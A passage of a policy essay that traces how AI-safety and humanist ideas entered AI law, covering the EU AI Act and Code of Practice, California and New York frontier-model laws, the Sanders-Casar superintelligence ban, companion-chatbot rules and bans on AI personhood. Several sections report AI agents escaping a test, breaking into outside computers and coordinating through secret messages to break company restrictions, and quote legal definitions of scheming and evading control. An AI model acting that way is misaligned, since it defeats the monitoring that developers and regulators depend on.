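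The final Act has such a chapter. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, inform the businesses that build on it, respect copyright and summarise the training data. Article 54 requires foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU. The heavier duties apply only to models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, the law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also add a smaller model with equivalent capabilities or impact. Article 52 makes companies notify the Commission when a model reaches the threshold, but lets them argue that it is an exception. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them (including by attacking them), reduce the systemic risks, protect the models from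 theft and report serious incidents.

The origins of the new chapter predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The Future of Life Institute had asked in 2021 for the draft to cover general-purpose AI, and EU governments were already discussing duties for such systems in the spring of 2022. The class of models with systemic risk came later, in the negotiations of late 2023, so ChatGPT could well have influenced that part.

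EU laws begin with recitals, explanatory passages that are not binding but help courts interpret the articles. *Recital 110* of the EU's AI Act lists risks from general-purpose models, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves. Both come from the technical framing, and neither originated with the EU's drafters. The first appears in the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU signed at a British summit on 1 November 2023. Much of the rest of the list, including the self-replicating models and a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city", closely follows a code of conduct that the G7 countries had published two days earlier. Negotiators agreed on the AI Act about five weeks after the summit.

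This also establishes the last part of the phrases' route into the Act, since the European Commission took part in both international negotiations and could bring their language to Brussels. It is harder to say who put the phrases into the international texts. By the time they reached the Act, they were standard diplomatic language, and a member of the European Parliament could have voted for them without having read a safety paper. The same list includes bias, discrimination and disinformation, so it covers concerns from all three traditions.

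Causes other than AI safety explain much of the chapter. After ChatGPT's release, publishers wanted copyright rules and smaller companies wanted information about the models they were building on, which accounts for Article 53. European law already required medical device manufacturers to test their products and report accidents, so the similar duties in Article 55 need not have come from AI safety either. The term "systemic risk" was already familiar from banking regulation. But product law usually classifies products by their purpose, and none of these causes explains why the duties should depend on how much computation was used in training.

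### A code with four named risks

The Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, a company that signs the safety chapter promises to decide in advance which systemic risks it will accept, assess each model against those limits, and decide whether to go on developing or selling it. It also promises to send the EU's AI Office a report before putting the model on the market.

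Every signatory must assess four risks, which CSET lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The Code describes loss of control much as a safety paper would, as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and it lists deception and resistance to changed goals as possible sources. In this case, it is publicly known how safety researchers' ideas reached the Code. Yoshua Bengio chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation, and Markus Anderljung, who studies how governments could regulate frontier models, was a vice-chair of the group on governance.

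Harmful manipulation is the risk in the Code that humanists could claim as theirs. The Code describes it as the strategic distortion of what people do or believe, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. A model like those in Hackenburg's persuasion experiments could pose this risk if somebody used it on a whole electorate. A companion chatbot that gradually replaces one user's friends would not, because nobody is running a campaign. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also applies only to companies that provide models, not to those that build systems with them, so a small firm that sells an artificial girlfriend running on someone else's model has made no commitments under it.

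The European Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta is not on the list. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it was more willing to make commitments about catastrophic risk than about copyright and documentation.

### What the EU enforces

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission had little power to enforce them. It gained the power to investigate, order changes and impose fines on 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). According to the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

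Meanwhile the EU delayed the rules it had started with, amending the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says this moved the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product. As a result, the chapter closest to the technical framing is in force, while companies have another year or more to comply with rules on hiring software, which AI-ethics researchers had worked on for much longer. The delay may have little to do with framing. Technical standards for high-risk systems weren't ready, and those rules affect far more companies, all of which could ask for a delay.

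The AI Office began using its powers quickly. Mätzler dates its first formal questions to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, disclosed that the office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents got into other organisations' computers during the summer. The companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Virkkunen said AI must remain under "human direction, oversight and control".

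*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 111*, excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. That exclusion makes sense for products that can't hurt the public until they are sold, but the OpenAI agent escaped from a test. Technical researchers had pointed out long before 2026 that if a model can cause harm before its release, a law that applies only from release may come too late.

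### From a White House order to two state laws

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, the day the G7 published its code. The order required companies to tell the government when they trained a very large model and to share the results of their safety tests. It applied to models that could seriously threaten security, for example by "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Until officials settled on a better definition, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological data.

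The figure of 10^26 operations is specific enough that earlier uses of it can help show where it came from. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave it as an example of a threshold. The match suggests that the idea of a compute threshold came from this small group of researchers. It is weaker evidence that the number did, because 10^26 is the first round figure above the estimates for GPT-4, and any drafter who wanted to cover only the next generation of models might have picked it.

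President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. By then California had tried to go much further. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 with support from the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the statement on extinction, which created a direct link between the statement and the bill. The bill would have required developers to be able to fully shut down a covered model, and forbidden them to release one that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. One clause covered harm from a model that acted with little human oversight.

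Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also by Scott Wiener, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The new law left out the shutdown requirement and the ban on unreasonably risky releases, so the threshold was probably not his main objection.

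SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, protects employees who report dangers, and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. It defines the dangers in technical terms. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons, a cyberattack or other crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's emergency office within 15 days. These include a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Fear of terrorists explains the weapons clause but not the one about deceiving the developer,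 which can apply even if nobody has been hurt.

The phrase "single incident" excludes most of the harms humanists worry about. A million people could gradually stop trusting what they read, or lose the habit of deciding for themselves, and no one could say exactly when it happened. The definition also excludes most of Kasirzadeh's accumulative route to catastrophe, up to the final shock.

New York followed the same pattern. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The signed law gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

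On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act in the Senate. It would have the Department of Energy test advanced models for dangerous behaviour, and companies that didn't comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day. It defines a "loss-of-control scenario" and "scheming behavior", which includes hiding true capabilities from human operators. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists the bill's referral to the Senate commerce committee as the latest action.

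A bill can use technical vocabulary without being based on a careful reading of technical work. The office of Rep. Sherman, a California Democrat, describes a House bill on ways to monitor AI for "self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation, self-replication". Safety researchers worry about the last two, but most of them think a machine could resist being switched off without being self-aware. Sherman argues from what happened to the Neanderthals, and Harari makes the same argument using chickens.

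### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Their earlier summary counted a machine as superintelligent if it matched people, but the bill's text is narrower. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that a system meets the bill's definition if it either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would prohibit anyone from building or deploying such a system.

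The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The scope of the ban depends heavily on how the law would define the capacity to deceive. Models have already deceived people in laboratory experiments, so read literally, the bill could ban products that millions of people use, although Casar said it would not pause all AI.

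The bill would immediately stop work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. Sanders and Casar compared the bill's 20-year maximum prison term with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and also wanted a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

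The condition for ending the pause seems badly designed. A president who disliked the department might refuse to staff it, even though this would prolong a pause he presumably disliked more. Sanders and Casar may have intended the condition as pressure, but it would let whoever controlled appointments decide how long the pause lasted.

The drafters seem to have taken their technical vocabulary at least as much from other legislation as from researchers. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill defines superintelligence as AI that exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit, certain characteristics. These include that it "matches or exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities" across most domains or tasks and that it has a potential capacity to modify its own functions. Sanders and Casar's summary repeats much of this almost word for word, and Biden's order had already used the wording about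 easy modification. Sanders, a senator on the left, therefore took language from a bill whose main sponsor was a conservative Republican. The shared wording is good evidence that the technical framing reached the Sanders and Casar bill, though probably second-hand.

Not all groups that share the sponsors' concern about superintelligence supported their proposal. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but that "a more measured approach" was necessary.

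### Whether Coxon's resignation started the ban

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he posted what was probably the most widely read warning about AI that September. Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon, who had done research for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that the two companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety and were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He expected superhuman systems that could "hack anything" and acquire real power, and denied that his warning was a marketing stunt. Common Dreams reported that Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent.

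The next day Sanders quoted the warning and promised a bill to ban superintelligence. It is clear from the dates that Coxon had not prompted the bill, which appeared two weeks later, although that exchange alone would suggest otherwise.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Sanders introduces a bill to halt construction of data centres |
| July | News breaks that OpenAI's agents have escaped a test |
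| 3 September | Sanders and Casar announce the superintelligence ban |
| 8 September | Coxon announces his resignation |
| 23 September | Sanders and Casar introduce the bill |

Sen. Bernie Sanders' office announced the proposed ban five days before the resignation, so the resignation cannot have prompted it. The announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, already included the pause, the new agency, the prison terms and the search for international agreements.

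However, it called the legislation "forthcoming", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the sponsors hadn't released the full text. Coxon could therefore have influenced anything they changed between 3 and 23 September, but the change to the main definition doesn't fit that explanation. Alarm over the resignation should have led the sponsors to ban more systems, but they narrowed the ban from systems that match human performance to those that exceed it. It seems more likely that a lawyer pointed out that the first version might cover models already on sale, though there is no public record of this.

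The resignation may have won the bill some support. Associated Press' *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who was among the industry employees endorsing the bill and who thought the current path would most likely end in existential catastrophe. Such employees may have found it easier to speak after Coxon had. The same report says that possible presidential candidates hurried to publish AI plans that month, including Newsom, who ordered faster work on a California law about independent oversight. The elections in November and in 2028 may also have motivated them.

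The July incident happened early enough that it could have influenced the bill, and the sponsors say it did. Their release describes more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. But Sanders already wanted to slow AI down. His March bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would have stopped data center construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* records that he spoke of billionaires deciding "the future of humanity", while Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez spoke of deepfakes, surveillance and electricity bills. The Future of Life Institute's statement had also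 called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025.

Most likely, Sanders already distrusted the companies, took a remedy that campaigners had been promoting for almost a year, and used the July incident to justify it. Coxon then gave him a witness from inside the industry. The incident also gave other legislators a reason to act, but they didn't all choose the same remedy. On 3 September two House members introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which, according to Common Dreams, would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents.

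### What a compute threshold catches

Nearly all these measures depend on counting the operations used in training. A common rule of thumb multiplies three numbers:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25, so the model is presumed to pose a systemic risk.

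A training-compute threshold has advantages for a regulator. A company can calculate how much compute it will use before training starts, whereas it can't know what a model will be able to do until the model exists. The threshold also spares small companies. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training a model with 10^25 operations costs tens of millions of euros.

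Computation is only a proxy for danger, and it becomes less reliable as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the computation needed to train an equally capable model falls by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, too few for even the European presumption to cover it. The American state laws may already have this problem, since Kaplan reported that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below their threshold. SB 53 still applies to Anthropic if the company has trained even one model above the threshold, but many of the law's duties concern only models above it.

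The EU can change which AI models its law covers more easily than California can. The European Commission can itself change the compute threshold or designate a model below it, while California officials can only recommend a new definition to the legislature.

A training threshold also does not account for how many copies of a model are running or what they can access. The OpenAI incident involved more than a thousand agents that found one another and cooperated. Together they could do things that a single agent perhaps could not, but running more copies does not count toward the threshold.

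The amount of computation used to train a model is nearly irrelevant to the humanist framing. Weizenbaum's secretary wanted to be alone with ELIZA in 1966, and that program required no training. Whether people confide in a chatbot depends on how it talks, what they need and how the company designed the product, so a legislator who began with Harari's worries would be unlikely to have chosen computation as the test. EU law accounts for this a little by letting the Commission consider how many people use a model when deciding whether to designate it. A modest model with a very large audience could therefore, in principle, face the heavier duties. No American measure in the table has an equivalent rule.

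### Appeals for international control

Abroad, campaigners have had more influence over wording than over binding law. In Britain, ControlAI, a campaign group that warns of extinction, drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour member of Parliament Alex Sobel then introduced. But Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills of this kind very rarely become law. An outside group can probably control a bill's text most easily when the government has no plans to pass it.

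Governments and the UN made three larger appeals in the autumn of 2026. On 21 September twenty nations, including Germany and Canada, called for a global body to oversee AI. The United States did not join, and the plan resembled one from Anthropic (Hallas, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, 2026). On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

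None of these appeals is binding. Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call, and most of the leading developers are in those two countries. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. In the same week he described superintelligence as a prize, saying that whoever wins it wins, while Sanders and Casar had wanted to put the word in a criminal statute.

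## Laws on machines that imitate, persuade or befriend people

Legislators regulated machines that pose as people several years before they regulated frontier models. In 2018 California passed a disclosure duty, a legal requirement to tell people that they are dealing with a machine or with machine-made content. The European Commission put one in its April 2021 draft of the AI Act. Harari and Dennett both called for one in essays in the spring of 2023, so their essays can't have originated the rule, though they may have helped to spread it.

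### Where the disclosure duty came from

The idea goes back at least to 2015, when the computer scientist Toby Walsh proposed a "Turing red flag" law that would require machines to identify themselves at the start of any interaction. He named it after the flag that Victorian Britain made someone carry in front of early road vehicles.

A trade in fake followers was the immediate cause of California's bot bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *SB 1001 (Hertzberg)* (2018), describes a company that had at least 3.5 million automated accounts and sold them many times over. At least 55,000 fake accounts used the names, photographs or other details of real Twitter users. The analysis also cites Oxford researchers who found that automated accounts supporting Donald Trump outnumbered those supporting Hillary Clinton five to one just before the 2016 election. The children's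 advocacy group Common Sense Media included Russian bots among its reasons for supporting the bill in *Common Sense Supports BOT Act to Identify Bot Accounts on Social Media* (2018).

The committee also quoted a New York Times article that called fake accounts "counterfeit coins in the booming economy of online influence". Dennett made the same comparison five years later, so a legislator who uses it today may not have got it from him.

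Robert Hertzberg, the state senator who wrote the bill, didn't object to all bots. His office ran one that reposted broadcasts of legislative hearings, according to *The California lawmaker who wants to call a bot a bot* (Eaves, 2018). But his first version of the bill covered anyone who used an undisclosed bot intending to mislead people. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, told him in *SB 1001 (B.O.T. Act of 2018)* (2018) that this raised serious free speech problems under the First Amendment. EFF later said the original bill would have covered parodies and art projects.

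The version that passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), applies only to bots that hide what they are in order to sell something or influence a vote. It would allow a bot to pose as a human friend for other purposes. Cooley's *California Regulates Online Bots* puts the penalty at up to $2,500 per violation.

The European rule had a broader justification. In 2019 an expert group advising the Commission wrote that people have a right to know when they are interacting with an AI system, and the 2021 draft applied this right to chatbots whether or not they were used to sell anything.

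It is harder to tell whether the essays helped the rule spread. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists eleven states with companion chatbot laws by mid-2026, and all these laws require reminders that the user is talking to a machine. The essays made the idea better known, and Marcus took Dennett's phrase to the Senate. But EFF had predicted in 2018 that other states would probably copy California, and the sponsors of the newer laws talk about children who died, not about counterfeit people. The essays most likely made it slightly easier to defend a rule that was already available to legislators.

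### What the AI Act says about manipulation and disclosure

Article 5 of the AI Act bans manipulation outright, but only when a system meets four conditions:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision.
3. Somebody therefore makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

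Hackenburg's persuasive chatbots might meet the first two conditions. But a changed opinion isn't yet a decision, and it would be hard to show that a new view of, say, housing policy had significantly harmed anyone. A chatbot that talked a suicidal user out of calling a doctor would be a much clearer case. The same article also bans systems that cause significant harm by exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since February 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

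The 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act banned only subliminal techniques and exploitation of age or disability. The European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques in June 2023, three months after the New York Times essay by Harari and his co-authors, so the essay could have influenced the change. Concern about chatbots may have prompted the stronger ban, but the drafters based its wording on the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, which covers misleading advertising. The phrases about appreciably impairing an informed decision, and about decisions people would not otherwise have made, come almost unchanged from that directive.

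Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and to mark synthetic text, images, sound and video in a form that machines can detect. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that they did. So must anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

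These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Many companies thought the Digital Omnibus had postponed the whole Act, which is why Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) stresses in its title that the duties were not postponed. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin’ to Me* notes a single extension, which gave generative AI systems already on the market more time to start marking their output. Negotiators agreed on a deadline of 2 December 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *EU AI Act Transparency Deadline Compressed to December 2, 2026*. The Omnibus also added two bans to Article 5, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's guide *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). From December 2026, one of them covers "nudifier" apps, which make fake naked pictures of real people.

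The duty to mark content is close to the watermark Dennett proposed. It wasn't in the 2021 draft. Negotiators added it in late 2023, so his essay appeared early enough to have influenced it, but so did several other possible sources. The pause letter had called for watermarks two months before Dennett did, the G7 code recommended them in October 2023, and Chinese rules requiring labels on synthetic media had been in force since January of that year.

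### Rules for companion chatbots

Disclosure does little for people who know they are talking to a machine and grow attached to it anyway. The newer American laws address such attachment more directly, although the first of them also relied heavily on disclosure.

New York passed a law on AI companions in May 2025 as part of the state budget. *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) defines a companion as a system that simulates a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking emotional questions without prompting, and keeping up a conversation about the user's personal life. The operator must make reasonable efforts to detect talk of suicide or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. The operator must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues.

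The definition excludes systems that companies mainly design and market for research, technical assistance or greater efficiency. A company could argue that this exclusion applies to a general assistant such as ChatGPT, which Matthew Raine's son first used for schoolwork. *The Rest of the West* (2026), the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the west coast laws, raises the opposite concern, that such definitions may cover more systems than operators expect.

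California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires a plan for suicidal users. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must send reminders every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. Injured users can sue for the greater of their losses or $1,000 per violation, whereas New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general. When Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025, he vetoed a stricter bill because he thought it might effectively ban chatbots for minors. By September 2026 he was willing to go further. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports new limits on chatbot sessions, and developers must now also assess the risks to children and submit to independent audits.

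New York's second law goes further by regulating what a chatbot may say. The law, which Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, lists a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" that operators may not offer to anyone under 18, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). A chatbot may not suggest to children that it is a real person, has emotions or opinions, or has an actual relationship with them. It may not flatter them or encourage secrecy. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B*, a version of the bill, also covers output that encourages children to isolate themselves or not to seek help from suitable adults.

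That text counts a user as a minor only when the operator actually knows it, which alone would give operators a reason not to ask. The law therefore requires age checks, and LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must offer at least one method that doesn't rely on government identification. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of the banned categories are vague. Praise for a child's essay, for example, might be flattery or politeness, and a cautious company could respond by making its chatbot less friendly or barring children from using it.

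The federal GUARD Act, introduced by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would ban AI companions for minors and make every chatbot disclose that it is neither human nor a licensed professional. It would also create crimes for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) objects that the bill violates free speech and leaves parents no say, and that some companions could help minors as tutors, coaches or therapists. A ban might deprive a teenager with nobody to confide in of something useful, but ITIF offers this only as a possibility, and bereaved parents were in the room with the committee.

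| Measure | Who it protects | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 law | All users | $15,000 a day | In force since November 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | All users, with extra duties for known minors | $1,000 per violation or actual losses | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, 2026 law | Under 18 | $25,000 civil penalty; a court may shut the chatbot down | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
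| GUARD Act (US) | Mainly under 18 | Criminal fines, $100,000 as introduced | Approved in committee; not law |

Other states are following. Oregon's and Washington's laws both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), and the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. Congress has moved more slowly. A Senate committee approved four more proposals on addictive design and chatbots in August, but Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* predicted a clash with a House package that several senators had called "toothless".

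### Deaths, lawsuits and the people behind them

Nearly every sponsor says these rules respond to harm that chatbots have already done. *'As New York's mom Governor, I'm taking action'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Hochul on "too many tragic incidents". Senator Josh Hawley told his committee that the GUARD Act was a response to chatbots that groomed children and drove them to suicide, and parents of dead or injured children attended both its introduction and the committee vote, according to his office's *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) and an earlier release. Megan Garcia campaigned for SB 243. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes Cynthia Montoya of Colorado, whose daughter Juliana started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year.

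New York's first law is a partial exception. The sponsor cited news stories about the consequences of companion chatbots in *Senator Kristen Gonzalez’s Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget* (Gonzalez, 2025), but said she had first introduced the two underlying bills in the 2024 session. That session's regular business ended in June, and Garcia didn't sue until October, so her case can't have prompted the first versions. It could easily explain, though, why the final law is mostly about suicide.

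The best evidence that the humanist writers influenced these laws is the work of the Center for Humane Technology. Its founders, Harari's co-authors Harris and Raskin, had warned in 2023 about machines that form intimate ties with users. The center helped to bring Garcia's case by advising her lawyers on the technology. Garcia, who became the senators' most effective witness, then testified to Hawley's subcommittee, and Hawley introduced the GUARD Act the following month.

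The center probably contributed by explaining how the product worked, not by persuading anyone that language is the operating system of civilisation. Garcia's lawyers had already brought similar cases against social media companies, so she might well have sued without the center. Senators had also been trying for years to protect children online. The humanist framing, unlike anger at technology companies, does explain why New York banned chatbots from claiming to have feelings. A law prompted by suicides alone could have required just crisis lines and age checks.

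China is a useful comparison because its officials dealt with the same products without American senators or testimony from bereaved witnesses. Five government agencies issued rules on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026 that took effect on 15 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Duball, in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, reports that the rules limit how models behave and hold providers liable. The December 2025 draft would have required services to remind users to take a break after two hours, hand conversations about suicide to a human, and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor.

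Chinese explanations of the rules sound partly humanist. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) names users' emotional dependence as a risk, alongside cybersecurity and information security. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists national security and the public interest among the aims. Two very different governments adopted similar rules within about a year, which suggests that the products prompted much of the regulation. The two cases aren't fully independent, though, since Harari has many Chinese readers and American lawsuits make news in Beijing.

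### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

Legal personhood seems like a natural subject for humanist critics. The first law against giving it to AI owed more to farmers.

Idaho passed that law in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, recounts that the sponsor, Tammy Nichols, told senators the agriculture industry had raised the matter because it feared rights for animals. Nichols also described a planned brothel in Texas whose robots were supposedly about to receive workers' rights. One senator who supported the bill said he loved his tractor and his car, "but they don't count". Nichols's first draft had denied personhood to "animals", which would have included human beings, and about a week later she replaced it with a version that said "nonhuman animals".

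Utah followed in 2024 with a longer list of things that cannot be persons, including weather and astronomical objects. Legislators in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri then copied the list, according to *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), an essay by Tony Rost in The Regulatory Review. The sponsor of Washington's bill was reacting to voters in the city of Everett who had given a river legal rights. The wording test traces these bills to Utah's list, but some of the legislators who copied it gave little thought to AI.

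*It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) counts four states that have enacted bans on AI personhood: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. North Dakota's inclusion is doubtful, because Liebman found that legislators had amended the bill until it merely defined the word "person". Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023) had also described the North Dakota law as a ban, and quoted its sponsor on how unexpectedly fast AI had grown.

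Since 2025 the bills have been about AI itself, and their sponsors give several reasons:

- **Religion.** Thaddeus Claggett of Ohio appeals to *imago Dei*, the doctrine that God made human beings in his image. He told reporters that a donkey's ability to speak would not make it human.
- **Liability.** Oklahoma's sponsor, Cody Maynard, wants to stop companies from blaming accidents on their software. His bill passed the state House by 94 votes to 2.
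- **Marriage.** In SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood*, Maynard also mentions people who try to marry AI companions, and says AI should have no more rights than a hammer.
- **Property and office.** Didonna (2026), in *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*, describes a Missouri bill that would stop AI from owning anything or serving as a company's officer, director or manager.

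At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Harari asked political leaders whether their countries would recognise AI systems as legal persons. He said that the law already treats companies as persons, and in some countries rivers and gods, but that humans make their decisions, whereas an AI system could run a company or file a lawsuit by itself. He urged leaders to decide soon, since bots had already been acting as persons on social media for a decade. *Why States Are Right To Reject AI Legal Personhood* (Terjesen and Ryall, 2026) describes the same Davos meeting as a sign of pressure for personhood and the state bans as a necessary limit. The speech came too late to have inspired the laws in Idaho and Utah or the Ohio bill.

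Pope Leo XIV reached the same conclusion as the legislators. He told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. His reasoning is closer to Maynard's worry about accidents than to Claggett's argument about a donkey.

The case for waiting is partly practical and partly moral. AI Frontiers describes a proposal by the scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein to let advanced AI agents own property and make contracts. An agent that could lose its property might obey the law to keep it, as companies do without being conscious. The moral case depends on whether AI could ever have experiences. Rost cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 percent that some system will have "inner experience"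 within a decade. He would keep the bans but make them expire after ten years unless legislators renewed them, or require a review if scientific opinion changed.

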